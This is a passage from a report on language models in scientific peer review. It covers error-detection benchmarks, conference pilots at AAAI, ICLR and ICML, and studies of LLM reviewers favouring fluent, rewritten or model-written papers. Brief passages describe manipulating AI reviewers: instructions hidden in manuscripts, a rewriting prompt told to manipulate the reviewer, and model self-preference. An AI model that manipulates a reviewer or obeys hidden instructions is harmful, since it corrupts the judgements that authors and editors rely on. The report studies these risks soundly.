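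The AAAI system had GPT-5 examine these five aspects in turn, write a review, criticise its own draft and revise it. Biswas and colleagues compared the result with a review from a single prompt. Two people also independently judged whether a reviewer should raise each of 35 of the alterations.

| What the alteration affected | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI system | Worth raising, according to both people |
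|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The overall gain was 21 points. The last column matters just as much, because if over a third of the planted errors aren't worth mentioning, a good reviewer would leave some out. Such omissions may partly explain the low scores for presentation and significance.

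Some errors were also found but left out of the final review. The step that assessed significance found 53% of the alterations of that kind, but the final review mentioned only 45%. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes the same problem in a different system, which identified errors in its working notes but omitted them from its reviews. That system found 27% of the errors in 115 papers with one reasoning error each, the best result in the comparison. However, it ran on a small model, and the main systems it was compared with did not use the leading commercial models.

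In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. They used LLMs to alter ICML 2025 papers so that one main claim in each no longer held, which gave 713 pairs of a paper and an error. The model under test then had to list the passages most likely to contain the error. GPT-5, the best of five models, included the right passage in its first ten guesses 39.1% of the time and in its first three 19.2%. Models have improved since then, but this task also differs from writing a review, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 39% and the newer results comes from better models.

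The benchmarks also give different results for which errors are hard to find. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. Their best combination, GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, an open-source tool from a University of Chicago lab, found 71.6% of the errors overall. It found 85% of the flaws in experimental design and analysis but only 47% of the small changes to formulas and numbers. By contrast, in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, GPT-5.5 with the long instructions found 91% of the mathematical errors in machine-learning papers.

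The scoring may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found only if the review quoted the altered passage and explained the problem. When they checked 40 of their planted errors by hand, 33 were real errors, and the doubtful ones were mostly changes to numbers or to claims about data. A figure such as "47% of mathematical errors" therefore applies only to one benchmark's errors, counted in one way.

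Across the benchmarks, different models find different errors. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together found 83.3% of the errors, about 12 percentage points more than the best model alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93.

Somebody would have to read all that output, though. The eleven systems that Litvak ranks made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many of these must repeat one another, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. When Nguyen and colleagues let the public use OpenAIReview, the most common reason for disliking a comment was that it described a problem that didn't exist. An LLM classified 109 of the 283 disliked comments this way.

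### How often do human reviewers find planted errors?

Human reviewers may do much worse. Between 2022 and 2024, a team including Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University worked with the organisers of a large AI conference to put a fake paper through its review process. According to slides from a NeurIPS tutorial, the team made three variants of the paper, each with one major error in a key contribution. The errors were in the main text, where reviewers could be expected to look. Kim and colleagues report that only one of the 79 reviews identified the flaw.

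*Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025) gives more detail from a talk by Shah. Of the 79 reviews, 54 did not comment on the part containing the error, 19 called that part sound, and one said it looked "really fishy". The article does not account for the other five. GPT-4 found the most obvious error every time. It found a less obvious one only when the prompt directed it to the relevant part of the paper.

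One in 79 is a startling result, but it comes from three versions of one paper at one conference, and the slides include a warning that it may not generalise. Liu and Shah considered GPT-4's 7 out of 13 comparable to human reviewers' results in older experiments, so those reviewers must have done far better than one in 79. *PRISM* (2026) reports that human reviews identified 31% of the critical flaws in a set of papers, which is between those two results, while the best LLM system identified 64%.

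Conferences also use several reviewers per paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Real reviewers probably tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower. A fair comparison would give the same altered papers to LLMs and to a normal panel of reviewers, but Zubeldia and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

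### What planted errors leave out

A planted error often contradicts other parts of the paper. In the example of the 14 dwarf galaxies, somebody changed only one number, so the abstract contradicted the table. If the astronomers had miscounted at the start, the whole paper would have repeated the wrong number, and comparing its parts would not have revealed the error. A model that is good at finding contradictions will therefore do better on planted errors than on mistakes like this.

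The same difficulty arises with experimental design. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether reviewers notice missing controls or inadequate experiments. Nguyen and colleagues planted design flaws, including p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). *Tampered ML* (2026) concentrates on such flaws, adding a realistic one to the design of a published machine-learning experiment. People then compare the two designs without knowing which is the original. Afterwards they learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is real and important. This guards against planting trivial flaws, but the flaw is still added to a design that somebody thought through properly. An experiment that was a bad idea from the beginning may be harder to recognise.

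Missing information is even harder for the models to notice. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy for them, so Litvak began deleting text as well as changing it. Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a statement that all measures and exclusions were reported, along with details of the preregistration, a public record of the analysis plan made in advance. Without this information, a reader can't rule out p-hacking, so a careful reviewer would ask about it.

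Planting errors doesn't work well for testing judgements of novelty and importance, because there is seldom a known right answer. SPECS tried to plant errors of significance, but the two people who checked 7 of them agreed that only 3 were worth raising. Nguyen and colleagues compared what people and LLMs commented on. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, including its novelty. This shows a difference in emphasis, but not whose judgements of novelty were better.

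Researchers can also look for mistakes that authors made themselves. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran an LLM checker on published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and a machine-learning journal. The checker found mistakes that had survived peer review, and could propose correct fixes for 75.8% of them. So LLMs do find such mistakes, but their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many the checker missed.

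Detection rates also depend on the mix of errors. Suppose a system finds 80% of numerical slips and 20% of design flaws. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, it scores 50%. If nine out of ten serious errors in real papers were design flaws and the rest were numerical slips, it would find only 26% of the serious errors. Litvak points out that the real mix is unknown. Nguyen and colleagues add that when an LLM invents the errors, it may favour kinds that LLMs notice easily, which would inflate the detection rates.

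### Papers about AI safety

No benchmark appears to give an error-detection rate for AI safety papers. Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 machine-learning preprints, of which the closest to safety are one on measuring how well AI systems can be explained and one on verifying the behaviour of neural networks. SPECS drew its papers from eight subject areas, of which game theory was the largest and none was devoted to safety. FLAWS probably includes some safety papers, since it drew on ICML 2025 in general, but Xi and colleagues did not design it to measure error detection in them.

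This may not matter much for ordinary mistakes. A wrong percentage or a misquoted source looks the same in a safety paper as in any other machine-learning paper, so models probably detect it at similar rates. It is often harder to judge whether the tests would have revealed dangerous behaviour, as with the imaginary model Larch. A weakness in the tests tends to be something the researchers never did, so it is more like Litvak's deletions than a wrong number.

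The seeded-error method could still be useful here. Suppose the researchers who tested Larch had first trained another model to hide mistakes and confirmed that their test caught it. Someone building a benchmark could delete every mention of that check from their paper and count how many reviewers ask for such a check.

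## What happened when conferences used AI reviews officially?

Several AI conferences have now used LLMs openly in or around their review process. The trials show that this is cheap, quick and fairly popular, but not that it leads to better acceptance decisions, partly because most conferences kept the model out of those decisions. The table starts with the trial in which the model was least involved in them.

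| Conference | Who saw the model's output | How it could affect a decision |
|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2026 | Authors, after answering the human reviews | It couldn't |
| ICML 2026 | Authors, before submitting | By improving the paper |
| ICLR 2025 | The reviewer, after submitting a review | By improving the review |
| NeurIPS 2026 | The reviewer, while reviewing | By changing the reviewer's opinion |
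| AAAI 2026 | Senior committee members at once, reviewers and authors later | As an extra review |

Using a model closer to the acceptance decision doesn't necessarily give it more effect on that decision. An author who repairs a broken proof with a model's help before submitting may gain more than one whose paper gets an extra AI review that the area chair only skims.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

AAAI received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got one clearly labelled AI review as well as at least two human ones.

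The system worked from the anonymous PDF. In early tests GPT-5 misread equations and tables in this format, so the organisers also gave it a text version that preserved mathematical notation and table layout. While examining the five aspects that SPECS also tests, GPT-5 could run Python code to check the experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work. The organisers told it to use only published papers from this search, not preprints. This rule excludes some unreliable work, but also a lot of recent AI research, especially safety research.

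GPT-5 checked its own draft for unsupported claims, factual mistakes and incomplete citations. A smaller model, o4-mini, checked the final version for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and clues to the authors' identities. It did not see the paper, so it could not check whether the criticism was right. The organisers read every review it flagged and found several papers whose acknowledgements or links revealed their authors.

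LLMs sometimes invent references, so Biswas and colleagues also checked the 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews. Every cited work existed, and the only mistake was a paper listed under the wrong venue.

The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, covered the cost with free credits. Some of the 22,977 papers were almost certainly about OpenAI's models, but the organisers did not ask about such cases in their survey.

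The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation. Before the pilot, AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* promised that the system would leave subjective judgements to people. Leaving out the score didn't fully achieve this, because the reviews listed strengths and weaknesses and GPT-5 had assessed the paper's significance, so a reader could often have guessed whether the review favoured acceptance.

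According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, senior program committee members, who do much the same job as area chairs elsewhere, and AAAI's own area chairs could read the AI review immediately. They used it together with the two human reviews to recommend which papers should go on to the second phase. Reviewers saw it only after submitting their own reviews, so it could not influence their first opinion. The founders of the Alignment journal plan to use the same order because they worry that reviewers would otherwise anchor on the AI report.

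Authors could reply to the AI review only if their paper reached the second phase. Those rejected in the first phase saw the AI review when they received the rejection, too late to point out a mistake. The same was true of the human reviews. At the end of the second phase, an LLM also summarised where the reviews agreed and disagreed, and only the senior members and area chairs could read this summary.

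### What the AAAI survey measured

Biswas and colleagues asked authors and committee members how much they agreed with statements about individual reviews, on a scale from −2 to 2. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table lists their five largest advantages, followed by the three criteria on which they did worse.

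| Statement about the review | Extra agreement for AI reviews |
|---|---|
| It accurately identified technical errors | 0.67 |
| It raised points I had not considered | 0.61 |
| It gave useful suggestions on presentation | 0.54 |
| It gave useful suggestions on research design | 0.49 |
| It was thorough | 0.48 |
| It overemphasised minor issues | 0.38 |
| It made technical errors of its own | 0.22 |
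| It made wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 |

These averages combine responses from authors and committee members in very different proportions. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, the AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human reviews 0.35, a gap of 0.36 even though neither group preferred either kind. Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found that authors preferred the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. The preference is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

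Respondents also knew which reviews came from a model. Only the human reviews carried scores that could get a paper rejected, so authors had a reason to resent them. Resentment can't fully explain the ratings, because authors whose papers were accepted also rated the AI reviews as more thorough.

Self-selection is another problem. Authors sent in only 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most 2.5% of the papers, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Respondents had also been fairly optimistic, with 57.8% saying they had expected AI reviews to be useful. Afterwards, 53.9% said the reviews were useful and 20.2% said they were not.

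Other researchers have compared AI and human reviews of the same papers, with mixed results. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure in their study. They also cite two earlier studies with conflicting results. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher than human ones on five of seven criteria, without knowing which were AI-written. But for 119 articles in BMJ Open, the human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

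At AAAI, 46.6% of the committee members who responded to a survey agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. An LLM sorted the survey's 320 usable written comments by theme. The most common complaint was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Respondents also complained about nitpicking, excessive length, misread content and a shallow grasp of the research area. Some objected to AI reviews on principle, and some feared that authors would start writing to suit the model.

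Of the committee members, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. But 1,305 of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, who had already submitted their own reviews. They received the questionnaire as soon as they could read the AI review, so some may have answered before the final discussion. The other 129 responses came from the senior members and area chairs, who had the AI review when they made their recommendations. The 13.8% figure is therefore weak evidence that AI reviews had little influence on the people with the most power over a paper.

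We also can't tell from this whether the changes were improvements. A reviewer who believed a false criticism in an AI review could have called the review useful and lowered the paper's score. Every paper in full review got an AI review, so there was no control group to compare the decisions against.

Even with a control group, it would be hard to say which decisions were correct. Jayaram and colleagues recount that in 2021 NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. The acceptance rate was 22.7%, so two committees choosing at random would have disagreed on 35% (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). A conference could repeat this experiment with AI reviews and see whether committees disagree less. But two committees that read the same AI review might agree because both believed the same mistake.

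### Advice for reviewers at ICLR 2025

ICLR gave its model a smaller job and tested it more rigorously. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment covering 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers. The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups and selected none of the reviews in the first group for AI feedback, half in the second, and all in the third. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 sent them private suggestions. Reviewers could ignore the suggestions, and authors and area chairs never saw them.

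The system looked for three problems: vague or unjustified criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model proposed suggestions, a third merged the two lists, a fourth removed anything inaccurate or petty, and a fifth standardized the format. The system was meant to sharpen the reviewer's own points without adding new ones. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of open models. The system pointed to a table that appeared to give results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

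Corrections like this were rare, because the system had to quote the passage that answered the reviewer's question and make no comment if it was unsure. Most suggestions were for the reviewer to be more specific.

The paper's abstract mentions more than 20,000 reviews, but only 18,946 received feedback. Another 2,692 were already good enough, and the suggestions for 829 others failed automatic quality checks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so the feedback probably led to about 3,300 extra revisions. Being selected for feedback added only about 14 words to a review on average, although reviewers who revised after feedback added 80.

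Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues chose these 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. This is good evidence that following the advice improves a review, but most recipients did not follow it. Reviewers incorporated only about 18% of all the suggestions, according to a count by the same model that had generated them.

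When a reviewer had been selected for feedback, the discussion that followed was also slightly longer, with authors' responses up 6% and reviewers' replies up 5.5%. The extra length could mean a better discussion or just more work.

The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others, a difference that Thakkar and colleagues found was not statistically significant. With about 7,700 papers in the first group and 3,850 in the second, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out a modest increase. Feedback could also change which papers get in without changing how many do, and acceptance rates alone would not reveal this. For instance, clearer reviews might help some authors answer their critics and make other papers' flaws more obvious.

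*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) asked 51 of these reviewers about the experience. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the feedback slightly above neutral for relevance (4.51) but not for constructiveness (3.88). Those who left their reviews unchanged tended to say that the suggestions were redundant or dealt only with wording. One who revised reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, perhaps because their reviews needed less work or they were less willing to take advice.

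In this small survey, 56.9% of respondents said they had revised their reviews, more than twice the share that Thakkar and colleagues measured among everyone who received feedback. The two studies define a revision slightly differently, but the gap shows that volunteers can be very unrepresentative. The AAAI survey also relied on volunteers, and nobody has a complete count to compare it with.

ACL Rolling Review, the review system shared by the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, began a similar trial in March 2026. Reviewers can paste the weaknesses section of a draft into a tool called REVAS, which checks whether the comments are specific and helpful. The tool is not given the paper. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) reports that REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews and that the reviews improved after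 editing. REVAS itself measured the improvement, so the result mostly shows that reviewers followed its suggestions. The organisers say a wider evaluation is needed and plan to check whether authors complain less about their reviews.

Some researchers want other conferences to start with this kind of tool. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) recommends that AI first check human reviews for unsupported claims, omissions, and scores that don't match the reasons given. That would go further than ICLR did, because the ICLR system did not receive the scores.

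### Feedback before submission at ICML 2026

Google offered ICML authors the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which divides a paper into sections and reviews each with the whole paper as context. It uses more computation on difficult sections and checks for invented references with Google Search, then combines the results. PAT processed about 4,500 papers between 14 and 26 January 2026, usually taking about half an hour for each.

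In their retrospective, Jayaram and colleagues report that 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered a survey would use PAT again. Among authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix, and 31% of those with experimental papers said it had prompted them to run new experiments. The last two results are more informative than a general rating of usefulness because they describe something the author did. But all three come from volunteers, and Google researchers wrote the retrospective with the conference's program chairs.

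The two published accounts of the programme also disagree, and neither explains the difference. The retrospective says that 73.3% of respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful. The later paper on PAT, by Jayaram and colleagues, gives 90.7%, based on 733 responses.

In the later paper, 64.8% of ICML respondents considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual. Authors complained that the tool misread PDFs, relied on outdated knowledge and marked correct proofs as wrong. Authors can often dismiss a false objection quickly because they know their paper well. In an official review, the same objection could take a reviewer hours to check or lead to the paper's rejection.

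Jayaram and colleagues also tested PAT on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. PAT found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16. These were real errors, not planted ones, but they were already public, so some of the corrections could have been in the model's training data. The version of PAT that ICML used ran on an older model, so its detection rate may have been lower.

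It is unclear how the programme affected the review process. If PAT helps authors fix real errors, reviewers have fewer to find. But Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing a weak paper's obvious faults may only make it look stronger, making it harder for reviewers to tell good papers from bad ones. Neither account compares the acceptance rates or review scores of papers that used PAT with those of papers that did not. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because authors chose whether to take part, and those who did may have been better organised or less confident.

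### Experiments at NeurIPS and EMNLP

In 2026 NeurIPS began a randomised experiment on LLM help for reviewers. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to one of three conditions: no LLM, a built-in LLM with little guidance, or the same LLM with more structured guidance. NeurIPS includes only papers whose authors have agreed, and it records all the reviewers' questions and the LLM's answers. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing how they were produced, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the AAAI survey.

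EMNLP's design protects authors from any harm the AI reviews might do. Its *Call for Main Conference Papers* says that the AI reviews will play no part in decisions, and authors must opt in to get one. Those who do see the review only after answering the human reviewers, and then rate its accuracy and relevance. The University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) says the findings are meant to help EMNLP, AAAI and other conferences plan future reviewing.

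*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) praises both experiments and argues that conferences should run such tests before they deploy AI reviewers. It also calls on organisers to test whether authors can manipulate the system, and to publish its prompts and model versions. AAAI says it tested its system against known attacks. It named its model and outlined its prompts, but kept the exact wording secret so that authors could not tailor their papers to it. Secrecy may well make manipulation harder, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the system.

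Neither NeurIPS nor EMNLP appears to have published results by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether AAAI has repeated its pilot for the 2027 conference. The NeurIPS results should show whether area chairs prefer reviews written with LLM help. But area chairs can also misjudge a paper, and they may prefer a detailed, well-written review to a short one that identifies the fatal flaw.

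## Do language models favour fluent or model-written papers?

LLM reviewers tend to give a paper a higher score after another LLM has rewritten it. There is weaker evidence that they favour a paper because a model wrote it. In real conference reviews, most of the apparent favouritism seems to arise because people who review with an LLM's help are more lenient towards weak papers, whoever wrote them.

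Suppose an LLM reviewer gives a model-written paper 7 out of 10 and a person's paper on the same topic 6. The reviewer may be rewarding smooth prose, which a good human editor could also have supplied, or stylistic habits typical of LLMs. The model's paper may also be better.

These explanations need different tests. Rewriting the person's paper without changing the research shows how much the wording affects its score. If an LLM and a human editor rewrite it equally well and the LLM's version scores higher, the reviewer probably favours LLM style in particular. Experts can judge whether the model's paper is better by comparing the two papers without knowing who wrote them. Changing only what a paper says about its author shows whether that information affects the score.

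### Papers written by a model

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference that received both human-written and model-written papers. They took 100 real ICLR submissions on ten topics, such as hallucination and code generation, and had DeepSeek models write 100 more papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers, the authors who answered them, and an area chair. Each paper's score was the average of seven ratings, and papers that scored at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

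The LLM-written papers averaged 6.21 and the human-written ones 5.94. The gap is small, but so many papers scored close to 6 that the simulated conference accepted 78% of the LLM papers and only 49% of the human ones. When Li and colleagues compared papers with the same keywords, the LLM paper scored higher in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%.

None of the LLM-written papers reported a real experiment. Running the experiments would have taken too long, so the system predicted the results and wrote them up. The papers were worthless as evidence, however good their ideas were. A reviewer who read only the text could hardly have known this.

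Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the papers in 15 of the pairs, with two people judging each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the LLM paper in 10 (33.3%), and the other three were ties. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time.

The 15 pairs were also those in which the LLM paper had the largest lead. The model is most likely to have made a mistake in these pairs, so people might have agreed with it more often on the other 85. However, the human papers were at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues removed their figures and appendices to disguise who had written them. The comparison shows that people did not share the model's strong preference in these pairs, but it doesn't show which kind of paper they would prefer in general.

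Li and colleagues think the model was responding to style. The LLM-written papers were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary, and papers with these features scored higher. But the team calculated this correlation across all 200 papers, so almost any feature that distinguishes LLM-written papers from human-written ones would correlate with a higher score.

In a more informative test, they had an LLM reword human papers paragraph by paragraph. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after the LLM had reworded 40% of the text. That rise of 0.25 is nearly as large as the original gap of 0.28 between LLM and human papers, so wording could explain much of that gap.

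The study also reports that human-written papers scored lower when their abstracts contained more negative words, such as "risk", "threat" and "misalignment". This would put safety research at a disadvantage, because it can hardly avoid such words. However, the word list also includes "gap" and "sparsity", and the papers may have differed in quality. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to the opposite with GPT-5-mini. The model overrated papers on the social aspects of machine learning, relative to human reviewers, more often than it overrated papers on reinforcement learning.

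### Rewriting the same paper

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* includes a larger experiment on rewriting papers with an LLM, which it calls "paper laundering". The LLM received a paper's source file and an AI review of the paper, then rewrote the paper in response to a single prompt, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The experiment used 60 ICLR 2026 papers, four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Across the 24 combinations of prompt and models, the average score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

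The rewritten papers contained no new experiments. Most edits were stylistic, adding cautious words such as "may" and "suggests" or emphatic ones such as "robust", but others added interpretations that the results did not support. One of the four prompts also told the rewriting model to try to manipulate the reviewer.

Some of the gain may have been deserved. If a reviewer complains that a claim is too strong and the author adds "may", the paper becomes more accurate. The evidence that the papers had not really improved comes mainly from an analysis of which words changed, and a blind comparison by experts would have been more convincing. The study argues that the rewriting serves the AI reviewer's preferences and makes papers more alike. The second point has some support, since the average similarity between papers rose by 6.5%, but papers can become both more alike and clearer.

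*Style over Substance?* (2026) also found that rewriting a paper can change an LLM's review even when the research content stays the same. LLMs did the rewriting in all three studies, so the results can't show whether LLM reviewers favour fluent prose or LLM prose. Comparing the LLM's version with a human editor's would help. In the laundering experiment, GPT models did all the rewriting, and GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This would fit with self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly.

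Instructions hidden in a manuscript can also raise an LLM's ratings, but ICML forbids these, whereas it allows authors to use LLMs for writing.

A rewrite that raises one model's score will often raise another's, because models tend to agree. In the same study, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Their reviews of a given paper were also more similar in content and language than human reviews were. Part of this similarity is stock phrasing. GPT reviewers used the words "if not, can you comment on" for 13.3% of papers. But the gap in similarity between AI and human reviews was even larger when the study compared only the weaknesses and questions.

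An area chair reads several reviews in the hope that their mistakes will partly cancel out. Three reviews from models that favour the same style of prose protect less against such mistakes than three from people who disagree.

### Do real reviews show the same preference?

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used the word-frequency method of Liang and colleagues and counted a text as LLM-assisted if the method attributed more than 15% of it to an LLM. These are the average ratings at ICLR 2024 and 2025, on a ten-point scale:

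| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews were more lenient towards papers written both with and without LLM assistance, but they seemed to be about 0.38 points more lenient towards the LLM-assisted ones. However, human reviewers judged the LLM-assisted papers to be weaker on average, which complicates the comparison.

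Suppose LLM-assisted reviews add half a point to the score of every weak paper and nothing to the scores of good ones. If 80% of LLM-assisted papers and 40% of human-written papers are weak, LLM-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and human-written papers gain 0.2. The reviews then appear to favour LLM-assisted papers, although the extra half point depends only on whether a paper is weak.

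In the real data, Sharma and colleagues found that LLM-assisted reviews rated weak papers about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but gave good papers similar ratings. LLM-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest papers and 2.2% of the strongest.

Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers. In the 10,945 papers with at least one LLM-assisted review and one human review, scores from LLM-assisted reviews were 0.34 points higher than those from human reviews for LLM-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human papers. With this control, the extra boost that LLM-assisted papers received from LLM-assisted reviews fell from 0.38 points to about 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

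This comparison still doesn't allow for general kindness to weak papers. Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper and used its rating as a measure of the paper's quality. They sorted the papers into four groups by this rating and repeated the comparison with the remaining reviews. The extra kindness ranged from −0.09 to 0.37 points and was not statistically significant in any group.

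That is good evidence against a large bias, but the control could hide a smaller one. A single human rating is a rough measure of quality, and it may partly reflect a dislike of LLM prose. Human reviewers rated weak LLM-assisted papers about a point lower than other weak papers. If they did so because of the style, controlling for their ratings means counting a matter of taste as a real fault.

The groups were also small, with 29 to 173 LLM-assisted papers each. In the strongest group, the extra kindness was 0.37 points, about as large as the original figure, but 29 papers are too few to tell whether it was real. A separate analysis compared different papers of similar quality and found significant extra kindness of about 0.5 points for papers rated 5 or 6. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to other differences between the papers. They may be right, but papers with these ratings are near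 the acceptance threshold, where a bias would do the most damage.

The detector probably also missed many LLM-polished papers. It relied on the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and flagged only 3.3% of papers at ICLR 2025. If many of the papers classified as human-written were LLM-polished, any difference in treatment would look smaller than it was.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews of ICLR 2025 papers. It scored LLM-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and human-written papers 1.62 points higher. But GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, so the larger gap for LLM-assisted papers could simply reflect lower scores from human reviewers. A reviewer that always gives 6.5 would be 2.5 points above the human score for a paper people rate 4, but only half a point above it for a paper they rate 6. Among accepted papers, the gap was no larger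 for LLM-assisted papers at any of the three conferences.

These findings don't contradict *LLM-REVal*. In the real reviews, most authors had presumably done their own research with some help from an LLM, and a person chose the final rating. In *LLM-REVal*'s simulation, one model wrote the whole paper and another judged it. Conferences will probably see more papers written and judged by models as fully automated research becomes common.

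### What if authors say that AI did the work?

ICLR now requires authors to describe their use of AI in the paper, so an LLM reviewer will often see this disclosure. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, tested whether it affects the rating. They replaced only the text of the AI-use section in 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. Depending on the version, the new text said that the authors had used no AI, had used it for writing, code or research help, had worked with an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments, or had left everything to AI.

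Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews of these versions. Five are LLMs, and the sixth, Jev, is a model that gives a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 10, that the reviewers gave without writing a review first. For Jev, the averages use its most likely rating.

| Reviewer | Rating with "no AI" | Change with "writing help" | Change with "AI agent" | Change with "AI did everything" |
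|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.52 |

Every reviewer gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work. The agent statement significantly affected ratings from Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research had no significant effect on any reviewer that Leysen and colleagues tested with them. A small penalty is still possible, but none of the 95% confidence intervals extended to a drop of more than 0.21 points.

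The experiment changed only the stated author, so it separates the effect of authorship from the effect of style. LLM reviewers gave lower ratings when they were told that a paper was AI-written, so any advantage that model-written papers have must come from the text itself.

The penalty also depended on how the researchers asked for the rating. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to write a review first, its penalty for a paper entirely by AI shrank from 4.12 points to 0.51. Perhaps a single alarming sentence counts for less once the model has discussed the rest of the paper.

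Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer ranks the papers and the top 27.4% are accepted. They then added a statement to one accepted paper at a time, disclosing the use of an agent. Some accepted papers would be rejected on a second review even without the statement, because the same model can give a different rating. For the reviewers with a significant penalty for disclosure, the statement added 8 to 18 percentage points to the share of accepted papers that were rejected.

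Ranking papers by Jev's probability-weighted average rating, instead of its most likely rating, made the effect far larger. With this ranking, the statement raised the rejection rate among the accepted papers by 77 percentage points. The most likely rating has only six levels, so small shifts in the probabilities often leave it unchanged. Those shifts do change the average, and many papers' averages were so close together that a small drop put them below the acceptance cutoff.

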